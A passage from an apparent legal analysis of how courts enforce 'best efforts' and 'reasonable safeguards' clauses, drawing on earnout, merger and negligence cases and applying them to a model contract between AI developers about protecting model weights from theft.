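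Trial judges in the Commercial Division, which hears large business disputes, are more willing to look outside the contract. In one case, the pilots' union ALPA had promised its investment bank that it would use best efforts to find someone else to pay the bank's fee. The judge compared the union's conduct with how it had handled the same arrangement in earlier deals, and found enough doubt to require a trial. In another, the developer of a block of flats had promised best efforts to obtain tax benefits for the owners. The judge measured the developer's efforts against the tax regulations and an official guidebook. The developer lost because it had filed an incomplete application and ignored several notices that the application was incomplete. Hall and Archer warn that a claimant who wins this way may lose on appeal.

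Elsewhere in the United States the risk seems smaller. According to a treatise on company acquisitions quoted in *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?* (Thau, 2021), "probably the overwhelming majority" of decisions have upheld best-efforts duties that lacked objective criteria. Courts applying Texas law require a goal or guideline, and one such court, in Maryland, accepted the goal of maximising a company's profitability.

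The model clause's reference to industry-standard practice would probably make the promise of "reasonable safeguards" enforceable, even in Manhattan. The promise of "best efforts to prevent theft" is more likely to be unenforceable, because it sets a goal but no way to measure progress towards it. The developers could remove most of that risk by naming a published security standard.

### Whether "best" means more than "reasonable"

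Many lawyers who negotiate contracts believe that efforts clauses form a hierarchy. A committee of the American Bar Association described five levels. "Best efforts", the highest, requires a party to do essentially everything in its power. "Reasonable best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" require progressively less. "Commercially reasonable efforts" does not require a party to do anything commercially harmful, and "good faith efforts" requires only honesty and fair dealing. If judges followed this scheme, A and B could raise or lower the required level of security by changing an adjective, as Calfee and Craswell's remedy for over-compliance requires.

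Most American judges do not follow it. Thau sorts their definitions of "best efforts" into good faith, diligence and "all reasonable efforts", and finds that a judge who adopts one of these usually applies it to other efforts phrases too. None of the definitions is as demanding as the committee's. The judge in a Florida lease dispute said one party's very demanding reading almost sounded like a duty to end the lease with a submachine gun.

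Adams (2019), in *Interpreting and Drafting Efforts Provisions*, thinks these judges are right but complains that none has explained why. He argues that what counts as trying hard always depends on the circumstances. A sponsored athlete who promises to do her best in a race may have to train at altitude, while a middle-aged amateur with a job and a family owes much less. Each owes what is reasonable for someone in that position, so a duty to do more would be a duty to act unreasonably. Judges would also have no way to decide how much more to demand, or whether a company must ruin itself to comply. Adams points to the confusion American courts have created with grades of negligence such as "gross", "reckless" and "wanton".

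Thau replies that companies pay lawyers to negotiate these words and often use two different versions in one contract, so a judge who treats them as equivalent overrides the parties' choice. He would read "best efforts" as requiring all reasonable steps and "reasonable efforts" as requiring one or some of them. Neither reading requires anyone to act unreasonably, which answers Adams's main objection.

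But Thau's definition of "reasonable efforts" demands too little. Adams had already criticised the same idea, which appeared in an English judgment, because a reasonable attempt may require several steps at once. For example, a developer that encrypts its weights but lets every employee copy them has taken a reasonable step without making a reasonable effort. Thau and Adams nearly agree on "best efforts", since neither thinks it requires more than what is reasonable. They still disagree about how little a party can do under "reasonable efforts", but a court that can detect only gross breaches will seldom have evidence precise enough for the answer to matter. Under the present law, Thau advises lawyers to concede the words "best efforts" to an opponent who overvalues them and to ask for something useful in return, such as a better price.

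### Delaware: all reasonable steps

Delaware's decisions carry particular weight because about two-thirds of America's 500 largest companies are incorporated there. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017), a pipeline company, Energy Transfer, had agreed to buy its rival Williams but became reluctant when energy prices fell. The merger could close only if Energy Transfer's tax lawyers gave a favourable opinion, and they concluded that they could not. Energy Transfer had promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain the opinion and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the merger. The state's Supreme Court treated both as duties to "take all reasonable steps to solve problems and consummate the transaction". It also said that a party that breaks such a promise must prove that its breach did not materially contribute to the deal's failure. Energy Transfer still won, because the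 trial judge had found that its conduct did not affect the lawyers' conclusion. The chief justice dissented and endorsed a version of the ladder, though Adams notes that he relied on an outdated edition of a treatise whose later editions report no general agreement about the lower rungs.

*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) is closer to the model clause because it concerned maintaining internal safeguards. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, had agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Until the sale closed, Akorn had to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to run its business in the ordinary course. The trial judge applied the test from *Williams* and found that Akorn had broken this promise by cancelling regular audits, failing to deal with serious weaknesses in its laboratory data, and relying on fabricated results in a submission to the American drug regulator. Fresenius had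 regretted the deal too, but it had kept working towards completion. The judge held that it had met its own promise of "reasonable best efforts" and could therefore withdraw from the deal.

Fresenius could prove all this largely because the merger agreement gave it access to Akorn's premises and records, which it used to send in lawyers and technical consultants before the case began. The model clause gives B no such right. Delaware judges have a different task when the contract defines the required effort, as in *Himawan*, *Alexion* and *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis*.

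### England and Canada

English contracts usually say "endeavours" instead of "efforts". A 1911 decision held that a railway company's promise of best endeavours required it to "leave no stone unturned", within reason, to develop traffic on another company's line. In a 1980 case about planning permission, the judge asked what a "prudent and determined man" would have done if he had wanted the permission for himself. This standard resembles Goetz and Scott's single-owner test because it requires a party to pursue the other side's goal as if it were its own.

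According to Adams, English judges began to rank the phrases only in the mid-1980s. The best-known attempt to explain the ranking is in *Rhodia v. Huntsman* (2007), where the judge suggested that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take only one reasonable course, while "best endeavours" probably requires it to take all of them. The contract used "reasonable endeavours", so the comparison was not necessary to his decision and does not bind other judges. Adams found no court that had applied it to the facts of a dispute.

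In *Jet2 v. Blackpool Airport* (2012), the airport had promised to use its best endeavours to promote a low-cost airline's services and all reasonable endeavours to keep the airline's costs down. The two sides agreed that these phrases meant the same thing. For four years the airport handled early and late flights outside its normal opening hours, at a loss, and then stopped at a week's notice. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that it had broken its promise, because flights at those hours were essential to the airline's business and the airport could not refuse them merely because they lost money. The majority said that how far a party may consider its own finances depends on the nature and terms of the contract. The judges also treated a clause as unenforceable if it had no ascertainable content, but not merely because its outer limits were hard to state in advance. One judge dissented,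 partly because the contract did not mention opening hours.

*RTI v. MUR Shipping* (2024) set a limit on what "reasonable endeavours" can require. MUR, a shipowner, had agreed to carry ore for RTI in return for payment in US dollars. In 2018 American sanctions on RTI's parent company threatened to delay dollar payments. MUR suspended its service under a clause that excused it only if reasonable endeavours could not overcome the problem. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs, which would have left MUR no worse off. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless held unanimously that MUR could refuse, because reasonable endeavours did not oblige it to accept something other than what the contract promised. The judges gave certainty for businesses more weight than whether the refusal was sensible.

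Canadian judges mostly follow *Atmospheric Diving Systems v. International Hard Suits*, a 1994 British Columbia decision that summarises the law in seven points. The first is that "best efforts" imposes a higher duty than "reasonable effort", and the second is that it means taking "all reasonable steps". Adams thinks these two points contradict each other, while Thau thinks the distinction is workable. Another point, which matters more for proof, is that a defendant that did not use best efforts cannot escape a finding of breach by arguing that it would have failed anyway. Inevitable failure bears only on whether the breach caused the loss, and the defendant has to prove it. If a foreign intelligence service stole A's weights, A could not defend poor security by arguing that nobody could have prevented the theft, though it might avoid paying damages if it proved this.

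### An efforts clause in an emergency

In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Commission ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine for EU member states, and the company promised "best reasonable efforts" to make and deliver them. The contract gave some guidance on this phrase by tying it to what a company of similar size and resources would do given the urgent need for a vaccine. By the end of March 2021, AstraZeneca had delivered about 30 million of the 120 million doses the Commission expected by then. The Commission sued in Brussels on 23 April.

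Eight weeks later, on 18 June, a judge issued an interim order requiring AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses on top of those it had supplied by the end of March. The doses were due in three instalments between late July and late September, and the company had to pay €10 for each one it missed. The judge found a serious breach because AstraZeneca should have also used its British factories for the EU's order. The contract named those factories, so the judge could identify a specific step the company had failed to take and did not have to estimate how hard it had tried overall.

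The order required far less than the Commission had sought, which was 120 million doses by the end of June and all 300 million by the end of September. AstraZeneca had delivered more than 70 million by the day of the ruling and needed only about 10 million more to comply, so both sides claimed victory. They settled that September, before a final judgment. The case shows that a judge can enforce an efforts clause within weeks when the shortfall is easy to count. Late vaccines were still useful, but an order issued eight weeks after a theft of model weights could not erase the thief's copy.

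### Which breaches courts catch

Claimants tend to win when the other party has given up on the goal, acted against it for its own gain, or ignored an obvious task. Falstaff abandoned most of the New York market. The publisher in the 1972 New York case fell out with its authors, commissioned a very similar book from someone else and sold it to their readers. The developer of the flats left its tax application unfinished. Each breach left evidence, such as a refused offer, a rival product or an unanswered notice.

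Parties that try, but less hard than they could, are much less likely to be found in breach. In *Holland Loader v. FLSmidth* (2018), a dispute over the marketing of mining equipment, a federal judge in New York read "commercially reasonable efforts" as requiring at least "some conscious exertion" towards the goal, but not so much as to endanger the company's own business. The company that had made the promise won without a trial. This fits Schwartz's finding about distributors, although Falstaff's defeat does not. Even in the Falstaff case, Bloor dropped his claims for the period before Kalmanovitz took over, when Ballantine's sales were already falling but Falstaff was still advertising and delivering as before.

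These cases are a selected sample. Thau notes that parties perform most commercial contracts without a dispute and settle most lawsuits. They are most likely to settle when both sides can predict the result, so the plainest breaches and the weakest claims often never get a written decision. Small shortfalls may never lead to a lawsuit, because the other party does not notice them or cannot justify the expense of suing. The scarcity of judgments against mild slacking therefore does not prove that judges would excuse it.

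The sample also over-represents relationships that had already ended or broken down. Bloor represented a bankrupt company with no future business to protect, and Fresenius was trying to get out of a purchase. Two AI developers that expect to keep dealing with each other have more reason to keep quiet about a breach.

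## Court decisions on efforts clauses with a defined benchmark

Some contracts name a benchmark for measuring a party's efforts, so the judge does not have to find one. An inward-facing benchmark is the party's own usual practice, such as how it treats its leading products, while an outward-facing benchmark is what similar companies do or would do. AstraZeneca's vaccine contract used an outward-facing benchmark, as does the model clause when it refers to industry-standard practice. With either kind, the judge still needs a comparator, which is an actual or hypothetical product, project or company to compare with the party's conduct.

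The fullest tests of these clauses come from Delaware disputes over earnouts. An earnout is the part of a company's price that the buyer pays only if the business reaches stated targets after the sale. It helps when buyer and seller disagree about what an unfinished product is worth. But the buyer then controls the work and saves money whenever the product misses a target, as Falstaff saved its royalty on every barrel of Ballantine it did not sell. Sellers therefore ask for a promise of effort. Judges in Delaware's Court of Chancery try these cases without a jury and explain their findings at length, so their opinions show which evidence mattered.

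### Himawan: no real company in the buyer's position

In 2010 the drug company Cephalon bought Ception, whose one important asset was an antibody that might treat a type of asthma and an inflammation of the oesophagus. Cephalon paid $250 million and promised up to $200 million more for approvals in each disease. The contract gave Cephalon complete discretion over development, provided that it used "commercially reasonable efforts". It defined these efforts as what a company with similar resources and expertise would do, given the work and cost involved. The asthma treatment won approval and the sellers received their $200 million. Cephalon stopped developing the oesophagus treatment, and in 2018 the sellers sued.

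In *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc*, the judge, Sam Glasscock, refused to dismiss the case and suggested that one could compare the buyer, Cephalon, with real companies in a similar position. The sellers proposed six, including Amgen, GlaxoSmithKline and Takeda, and argued that these had continued developing treatments for the same disease. Cephalon replied that the six had revenues of $14 billion to $48 billion when it had $2.2 billion, and pointed to other companies that had stopped after disappointing clinical trials. After hearing five days of evidence, Glasscock (2024) called his own suggestion "unworkable" because no company had faced Cephalon's actual conditions and the proposed comparators also differed from one another.

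Glasscock instead imagined a reasonable company with the buyer's own constraints and risks. If that company would have gone ahead out of self-interest, the buyer had to do so too. The buyer could consider all its costs, including the milestone payment itself, and the other projects it would have to give up. This is much less demanding than the duty to take "all reasonable steps" that Delaware's Supreme Court found in *Williams*. Glasscock thought *Williams* and *Akorn* unhelpful because they concerned the period before a merger closes, when an efforts clause makes the closing more certain. His test is also the opposite of Goetz and Scott's single-owner test, because it lets the buyer ignore what the sellers would gain.

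The sellers objected that a clause read this way forbids only conduct that would hurt the buyer anyway. Glasscock replied that they could have bargained for more.

The evidence favoured the buyer on that test. In Ception's main trial, patients who took a placebo also reported improvement, so the trial could not show that the drug relieved symptoms. Cephalon hired two of Ception's former scientists, spent more than $7.5 million and put three plans to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which rejected them all. It ended the programme in November 2011. Teva, a larger company, had bought Cephalon a month earlier. It spent about $1 billion on the asthma treatment and did not commission a review of the abandoned programme until December 2016. The sellers called those years of inaction a breach. Glasscock accepted that Cephalon could have done more, but said that this was not the test. The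 sellers had to prove that the inaction was commercially unreasonable, and he held that they had not done so.

He mentioned two companies that had dropped treatments for the same disease after similar failures, but only to support a conclusion he had reached without them. Comparisons with real companies may still be useful as support, even when no company is similar enough to set the standard.

### Alexion: a hypothetical similar company

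In 2018 Alexion bought Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody against rare autoimmune diseases, for $400 million plus up to $800 million in eight later payments. For seven years Alexion had to use commercially reasonable efforts, measured by what a similarly situated company would do. The judge, Morgan Zurn, found no real company in a comparable position. She ruled against Alexion after comparing it with what *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach of Commercially Reasonable Efforts Obligation*, a note by the law firm Goodwin Procter, calls a "hypothetical, similarly situated biotechnology company".

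The programme suffered from bad luck. Contamination ruined most of the drug supply, and the pandemic halted the trials while competitors continued theirs. In April 2020 Alexion moved much of the programme's money to other products. In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Zurn (2024) found the breach in the later decision to terminate the programme, in December 2021.

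Five months before that decision, the much larger AstraZeneca had bought Alexion and promised its own shareholders that the purchase would save $500 million a year. Within three weeks, Alexion paused a trial that was due to treat its first patient the following week. In September it received early data from a study in healthy volunteers. Staff assessed the data the same day and found the drug's safety profile unchanged, but by the next day people inside the company expected development to stop. Alexion later cited these data as its main reason for stopping. Zurn found it more likely than not that the pursuit of savings had influenced or driven the decision.

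Both judges compared the buyer with a hypothetical company, and the results differed partly because the facts did. Cephalon stopped after the regulator had rejected all its plans, whereas Alexion stopped shortly after its owner changed. But the outcome also depends on how much of the buyer's own situation the judge attributes to the hypothetical company. Glasscock's hypothetical company had all of the buyer's constraints. A typical company developing Syntimmune's drug would have known what Alexion knew about the drug's safety and competitors, but it would not have had to meet AstraZeneca's promise. An outward-facing benchmark can exclude pressures of that kind, which is probably its main advantage for the party relying on the efforts clause.

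Expert witnesses helped Zurn test Alexion's explanation. The data showed that many volunteers had produced antibodies against the drug. Michael Kinch, the sellers' expert on antibody development, testified that all or nearly all drugs of this type provoke such a response and that it is not a safety concern in itself. He also explained how investigators recognise a dangerous build-up of a drug. John Russell, the sellers' other main expert, assessed the market and the competition, which mattered because a safe drug may still not be worth developing.

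Some of the most useful expert opinions were formed before the case went to trial, which makes them harder to dismiss than those of witnesses hired for a lawsuit. An immunologist at AstraZeneca and an outside specialist looked at the data in 2021 and saw no safety concern, and a consultant hired by Alexion found enough evidence to resume the study.

### Johnson & Johnson: the buyer's own priority products

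Johnson & Johnson agreed in February 2019 to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion later. Eight of the ten later payments depended on FDA clearances for two robots, and the other two depended on sales. The robots were iPlatform, designed mainly for abdominal surgery, and Monarch, which guides a thin scope into the lungs.

Johnson & Johnson already had a surgical robot, Verb, which was behind schedule. Auris's managers feared Verb would compete with iPlatform inside the company, so they negotiated an inward-facing benchmark. Johnson & Johnson had to match its usual practice for "priority medical device products of similar commercial potential at a similar stage" of development. It could consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval, competing products and expected profit. A separate provision barred the company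 from acting with the intention of avoiding an earnout payment, or letting the cost of a payment influence its decisions.

The word "priority" helped the sellers greatly because it limited the comparison to products Johnson & Johnson cared about. Without such a limit, a company held to an inward-facing benchmark can defend its neglect of one product by showing that it neglected its others equally. Friendly had rejected that excuse when Falstaff used the neglect of its own beers to justify its neglect of Ballantine. The contract did not define a priority device, but both parties understood that Johnson & Johnson had only one comparable device, an orthopaedic surgery robot called Velys. The company had given the Velys team tight deadlines and cash rewards for quick FDA clearance, and had started with a simple version of the product.

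Fortis Advisors, which represented Auris's former shareholders, sued in October 2020. The trial judge, Lori Will, found that Johnson & Johnson had treated iPlatform differently from Velys in four ways. LeGrow (2026) detailed them in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, when the case reached Delaware's Supreme Court.

Within days of the purchase, Johnson & Johnson started Project Manhattan, a contest between iPlatform and Verb. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven difficult operations with both robots. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to get an early iPlatform prototype ready, using quick fixes that set back the robot's development. Both robots completed the operations and Johnson & Johnson preferred iPlatform, but the contest brought iPlatform no closer to clearance. Vice Chancellor Will considered this episode alone enough for a breach, because a priority product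 would not have had to compete for its survival.

The company then combined the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees into the iPlatform team, which had just been their rival. Within a year, every engineer in iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left. An internal forecast had allowed for a one-year delay from combining the robots. When the chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined product was valued at less than the two separate ones, his finance chief told him that the figure improved after accounting for the effect on the contingent payment, and Gorsky approved the plan.

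Similarly, one of Teva's programme leaders wrote that the oesophagus treatment was scientifically worth pursuing, but that the $200 million milestone might be "the 'killer'". This did little to help the sellers in *Himawan*, because their contract let the buyer count the payment as a cost. Johnson & Johnson's contract forbade this, so the finance chief's answer became evidence of a breach.

Johnson & Johnson also changed the order in which it would seek clearance for different operations. Auris had planned to start with simple ones, such as hernia repair, and add harder ones later. Surgical robots usually reach the market this way, as Velys had. Johnson & Johnson insisted on starting with gastric bypass, so that iPlatform could compete with the leading robot, da Vinci, and help sell Johnson & Johnson's surgical instruments. Auris had concluded before the sale that it could not get clearance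 for gastric bypass by the 2021 deadline.

The last difference concerned staff pay. In June 2020 Johnson & Johnson replaced the bonuses linked to the contract's targets with a single bonus for a vaguer goal, due two years after the first contractual deadline. Executives told Auris employees that the original targets had been "canceled". Two months earlier, the company had reduced the value of the earnouts in its accounts to zero, which gave it a gain of about $984 million. By the end of 2021 it had shelved iPlatform without submitting it to the FDA, and it paid none of the $2.35 billion in earnouts.

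These facts satisfy the condition for proof that Corrao and colleagues describe. A company that treated iPlatform like Velys would have had no reason to forecast that its own actions would cause a year's delay, or to drop the targets from a pay plan. With an inward-facing benchmark, the evidence for both sides of the comparison is also in one company's files, which a court can order it to disclose. The sellers in *Himawan* had no such access to Amgen's or Takeda's files.

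### Why the ten factors did not excuse the buyer

On appeal, Johnson & Johnson challenged Will's reading of the contract but not her factual findings. It argued that the ten factors protected its business judgment. It said that Project Manhattan had examined safety and efficacy, that the combination with Verb had reduced commercial risk, and that the more ambitious first operation served competitiveness and profit.

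LeGrow rejected Johnson & Johnson's reading because of the order of the clause's requirements. The clause first required efforts to achieve each target, then set the level of those efforts by reference to priority products, and only then allowed the company to consider the factors. The factors could therefore adjust its efforts within that level but could not lower the level. If any factor could justify any decision, the company could without consequence have treated iPlatform in ways it never treated Velys, and "priority" would have meant nothing. That reading would also have let the company count savings on the earnout as profit, which the contract expressly forbade.

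The factors did help Johnson & Johnson with Monarch. One target depended on a catheter that destroys diseased lung tissue, and a patient had died during a study of it. Fortis argued that the company should have started a new study promptly. The company instead tried to persuade the FDA that no new study was needed, failed, and missed the deadline. Will called its efforts on the Monarch targets flawed in hindsight but commercially reasonable. LeGrow agreed that the factors let the company choose among reasonable routes to a target, but they did not let it take steps that would predictably undermine the target to serve another business aim.

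A judge can apply this distinction without measuring how hard anyone worked, because a company's plans and forecasts often show what it was trying to achieve. The distinction is of little use against a company that pursues the right goal slowly.

The comparison with Velys is weaker than the result suggests. One product is weak evidence of a company's "usual practice", and Velys may have avoided an internal contest only because it had no internal rival. Because Johnson & Johnson did not dispute the findings, the Supreme Court did not have to consider how close a comparator must be. The documents about delay and the contingent payment would have damaged the company's case whatever the comparator.

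### The milestone whose route closed

The largest payment for a clearance, $400 million, was due if iPlatform obtained "510(k) premarket notification" for two abdominal procedures by the end of 2021. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In August 2019 the FDA announced that first-generation surgical robots like iPlatform no longer qualified. In January 2020 it confirmed that iPlatform could use the De Novo route, which is meant for new kinds of device and usually takes longer.

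Johnson & Johnson's own analysts expected a delay of about 60 days, and Auris had built five spare months into its schedule. Vice Chancellor Will therefore thought the change in clearance route made no real difference to the bargain. She held that Johnson & Johnson had to pursue De Novo clearance as a substitute, relying on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten duty in every Delaware contract that courts use to fill gaps.

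LeGrow reversed this part of the decision. The covenant applies only when a contract is silent about an event that the parties could not have anticipated, and she found neither condition met. The parties had named the 510(k) route in every regulatory milestone instead of referring to "regulatory approval" in general, although De Novo already existed when they signed. The contract also stated that developments at the FDA might affect the company's efforts and that some payments might never come due.

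The parties could also have foreseen the change. In October 2018 the FDA had told Auris that the 510(k) route might be unavailable because of iPlatform's unusual technology, and a month later it announced plans to reform that route. Fortis answered that 510(k) had been the only logical route at the time. LeGrow considered this an argument about how likely the change was, whereas the test under the covenant is whether reasonable parties could have anticipated the change and bargained over it. An earlier decision similarly left partners who had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service", as regulators then defined it, free to compete in a kind of mobile service that regulators created later.

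She suggested wording that would have kept the sellers from losing $400 million in possible payments: "510(k) or any successor or alternative pathway". Scott and Triantis recommend the same technique for price indexes.

The other iPlatform milestones survived. They too required 510(k) clearance, but once iPlatform had De Novo clearance for one use, it could serve as its own precedent for later 510(k) applications. Johnson & Johnson therefore still had to seek De Novo clearance as a step towards those milestones. The promise of effort was vague enough to apply under the new regulations, but the first milestone was defined too exactly to do so.

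### Damages for a lost chance

Nobody can know whether iPlatform would have won its clearances if Johnson & Johnson had tried properly. A court could ask whether each target would more likely than not have been met and then award the whole payment or nothing, but a seller with a 55 percent chance would receive everything and one with a 45 percent chance nothing. Will instead multiplied each payment by the probability of success. She took the probabilities from estimates that the parties had made before the merger, and combined them into 75 percent for the first milestone and 80 percent for the other five, which were worth $150 million each:

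0.75 × $400 million + 0.80 × $750 million = $300 million + $600 million = $900 million

Without the first milestone, the award for breach of the efforts clause falls to $600 million. LeGrow upheld the method and the 80 percent figure over Johnson & Johnson's objection that De Novo applications generally succeed only about half the time. She accepted Will's finding that the change of route had made no material difference to this robot.

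The judgment also included about $61 million for fraud. Ten days after his deal team learned about the patient's death and the FDA investigation that followed, Gorsky had told Auris's founder that the $100 million payment for the lung treatment was so certain that it was effectively part of the upfront price. According to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm, the final agreed judgment was about $811 million.

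Under this way of calculating damages, a buyer gains nothing by breaching to avoid a milestone payment if the sellers are sure to sue and win. It would owe the payment multiplied by the probability of reaching the milestone, which is also what it could expect to pay if it performed. If it thinks the sellers have only a 50 percent chance of proving their case, it expects to save half that amount by breaching.

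In her separate opinion on damages in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Zurn (2025) used the same approach for the seven remaining milestones and discounted each payment to its value at the time of the breach. The payments totaled $670 million, of which she awarded $180.9 million, or 27 percent. She had already awarded $130 million for the first milestone, which she found the drug had achieved.

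The parties gave her three kinds of evidence about the probabilities. Syntimmune's largest shareholder had valued its own rights soon after the sale, estimating a 53 percent chance of a first FDA approval and about a 10 percent chance of reaching $1 billion in annual sales. Those estimates would give expected payments of about $366 million before discounting. Kinch used a database he had built of experimental medicines and their outcomes. His figures imply a 40 to 68 percent chance of a first approval, but he conceded that companies often do not report failed trials, which could make such estimates too high.

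Alexion's internal figures were the third source. Before the disputed data arrived, the company gave the drug a 34 percent chance of approval in one disease and 30 percent in another. If those chances were independent, the drug had a 54 percent chance of at least one approval, which is close to the shareholder's estimate. Alexion later cut both figures to 10 percent. A judge has reason to distrust the lower figures, because the company produced them while moving towards the decision that broke the contract. Estimates from the time of signing are safer, since neither side knows then whether an error will help or hurt it.

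### The cost of proof

In the dispute over whether Johnson & Johnson had tried hard enough, the parties produced more than 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses for 78 days before trial. The ten-day trial included 23 fact witnesses, nine experts and more than 6,200 exhibits, and led to a 144-page opinion. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2026, five years and three months after Fortis sued.

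| Dispute | Benchmark | Suit | Trial | Ruling on breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himawan v. Cephalon | Outward-facing | February 2018 | 5 days | April 2024 | Buyer won |
| Syntimmune's sellers v. Alexion | Outward-facing | 2020 | 7 days | September 2024 | $180.9 million for breach of the efforts clause |
| Fortis v. Johnson & Johnson | Inward-facing | October 2020 | 10 days | September 2024, largely upheld January 2026 | $600 million for breach of the efforts clause |

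A defined benchmark did not make these cases cheap to litigate, and it may even have increased the evidence the courts had to hear. The court in the Johnson & Johnson case had to learn how the company treated Velys as well as iPlatform, and Glasscock heard about half a dozen companies that he then decided not to use as benchmarks. These are the back-end costs that Scott and Triantis describe, and they are worth incurring only when the sum in dispute is very large. In a footnote, Zurn quotes a treatise on how little time a judge can spend calculating exact losses, and admits that her opinion has probably exceeded it.

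More exact drafting would not have removed all the expense. The first Alexion milestone depended on five written criteria for a successful early trial of the drug, and the parties still disputed what two of them meant and whether the data met them.

Some sellers' claims are dismissed before trial. Zimmer Biomet, a medical device company, bought Embody in 2022 and paid $72.5 million of a possible $120 million earnout. *Earnouts* (2026), a post on a blog for deal lawyers, reports that in May 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed the claim that Zimmer Biomet had broken its promise of commercially reasonable efforts and let only a narrow fraud claim continue. Another seller, the founder of Saama Technologies, lost a bid that year for an earnout of nearly $68 million, and the court awarded the company about $7.3 million. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* does not connect that result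 with any failure to try, so it is not evidence about efforts clauses.

### An order to keep trying

All three earnout disputes were about money for a project that had already ended. In October 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a different remedy, an order requiring a company to continue its efforts. Verisk, a data company, had agreed in July 2025 to buy AccuLynx, which makes software for roofers, for $2.35 billion (Simpson, 2026, *Delaware High Court Affirms Order for Verisk to Honor AccuLynx Merger Agreement*; MLex, 2026, *Verisk Analytics ordered to proceed with $2.35bn AccuLynx merger by Delaware judge*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers for harm to competition, asked for more information. On 24 December, two days before the contract's deadline, the agency insisted on receiving everything it had requested, and Verisk declared the agreement at an end.

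In *Verisk Analytics Inc. v. AccuLynx.com* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery held after a four-day trial in June that Verisk had no right to terminate the purchase agreement. It ordered Verisk to perform the agreement, including by using commercially reasonable efforts to obtain antitrust clearance and completing the purchase if the FTC approved. It also awarded $3.85 million for direct costs and interest. The appeal ended on 23 October, ten months after the attempted termination, so the dispute was resolved far sooner than the earnout cases.

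The ruling gives little guidance on how to prove a lack of effort. AccuLynx argued that Verisk had broken its efforts promise, but only as an alternative. According to another law firm's analysis, Paul, Weiss's *Delaware Court Orders Specific Performance of Merger After Buyer's Willful Conduct Triggered FTC Second Request*, the court based its decision on a term that stopped a party from terminating if its own wilful conduct was the primary cause of the failure to meet a closing condition. AccuLynx did not have to show bad faith.

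The order shows that a judge will sometimes compel a party to make an effort, as well as award money when it doesn't. This order requires little supervision, because it has a single goal and the FTC will notice if Verisk fails to send what it asked for. EconoTimes' *Verisk Says AccuLynx Transaction Still Awaits FTC Review* (2026) reports Verisk's statement that it would comply and that the purchase still depended on the FTC's review. If Verisk answers the FTC slowly or argues its case without conviction, AccuLynx will have to return to court and prove that Verisk's efforts were not commercially reasonable.

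## Reasonable care and industry practice in negligence and data-security cases

Each contract in the Delaware earnout cases at least outlined the standard that the judge applied. Negligence law is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. With no contract to start from, judges in negligence cases have long had to decide what reasonable care requires and how far an industry's usual practice settles the question. The second half of the model clause, "reasonable safeguards consistent with industry-standard practice", uses both ideas, so a judge interpreting it would probably look to those cases.

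### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage, the Delaware Breakwater, in fair weather at about midnight. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening, and on the evening before the gale it had warned of strong winds, but neither tug received the forecast. The tugs' owner had supplied no radios, and the masters' own radios were out of order.

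In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held a tug owner liable for not providing its tugs with radios, even though only one company on the coast did so. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and tugs pulling half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre once a storm reached them. Hand accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

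That statement went further than the case needed. Hand also found no settled custom, because some tugs had radios and others did not, and said that in such a case the court could simply side with the more careful. Later courts have nevertheless adopted the broader principle. In 1974 Washington state's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people of that age. A federal appeals court said in 2013 that even formal industry standards do not settle whether someone was negligent.

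Hand looked at other tugs on the same route to decide what a prudent master would have done with the forecast. Four tows had taken shelter at the Breakwater after the milder morning forecast, and two of their masters testified that the forecast had influenced them. Hand remarked that courts seldom have the opinion of impartial experts "confirmed by their own conduct at the time". The AI equivalent might be a rival developer that received the same warning of an attack as A and cut off remote access to its weights that day.

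The case also involved a contract term much like the model clause. It excused the barges' owner for the lost coal if the owner had used "reasonable means" to make the barges seaworthy. Hand rejected the excuse because the inspections of the pumps had been perfunctory and the evidence did not show due diligence. The owner had to prove reasonable care because the contract made it an excuse. The model clause makes reasonable care a promise, so B has to prove that A fell short.

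In a negligence case, then, developers could not defend weak security merely by showing that every developer's security was equally weak. A contract may be different, because the parties can agree to make industry custom the standard. A would argue that "consistent with industry-standard practice" does that, and B would answer that the safeguards must be reasonable as well as customary. The clause supports either reading. The wording "reasonable safeguards, and in any case no less than industry-standard practice" would have made custom a minimum and left a court free to require more.

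### Burden, probability and loss

Fifteen years later Hand offered a way to decide which precautions a careful person takes. In January 1944 a row of barges broke away from a Manhattan pier after workers from a tug failed to secure the lines properly. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour.

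In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand wrote that the duty to take a precaution depends on three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

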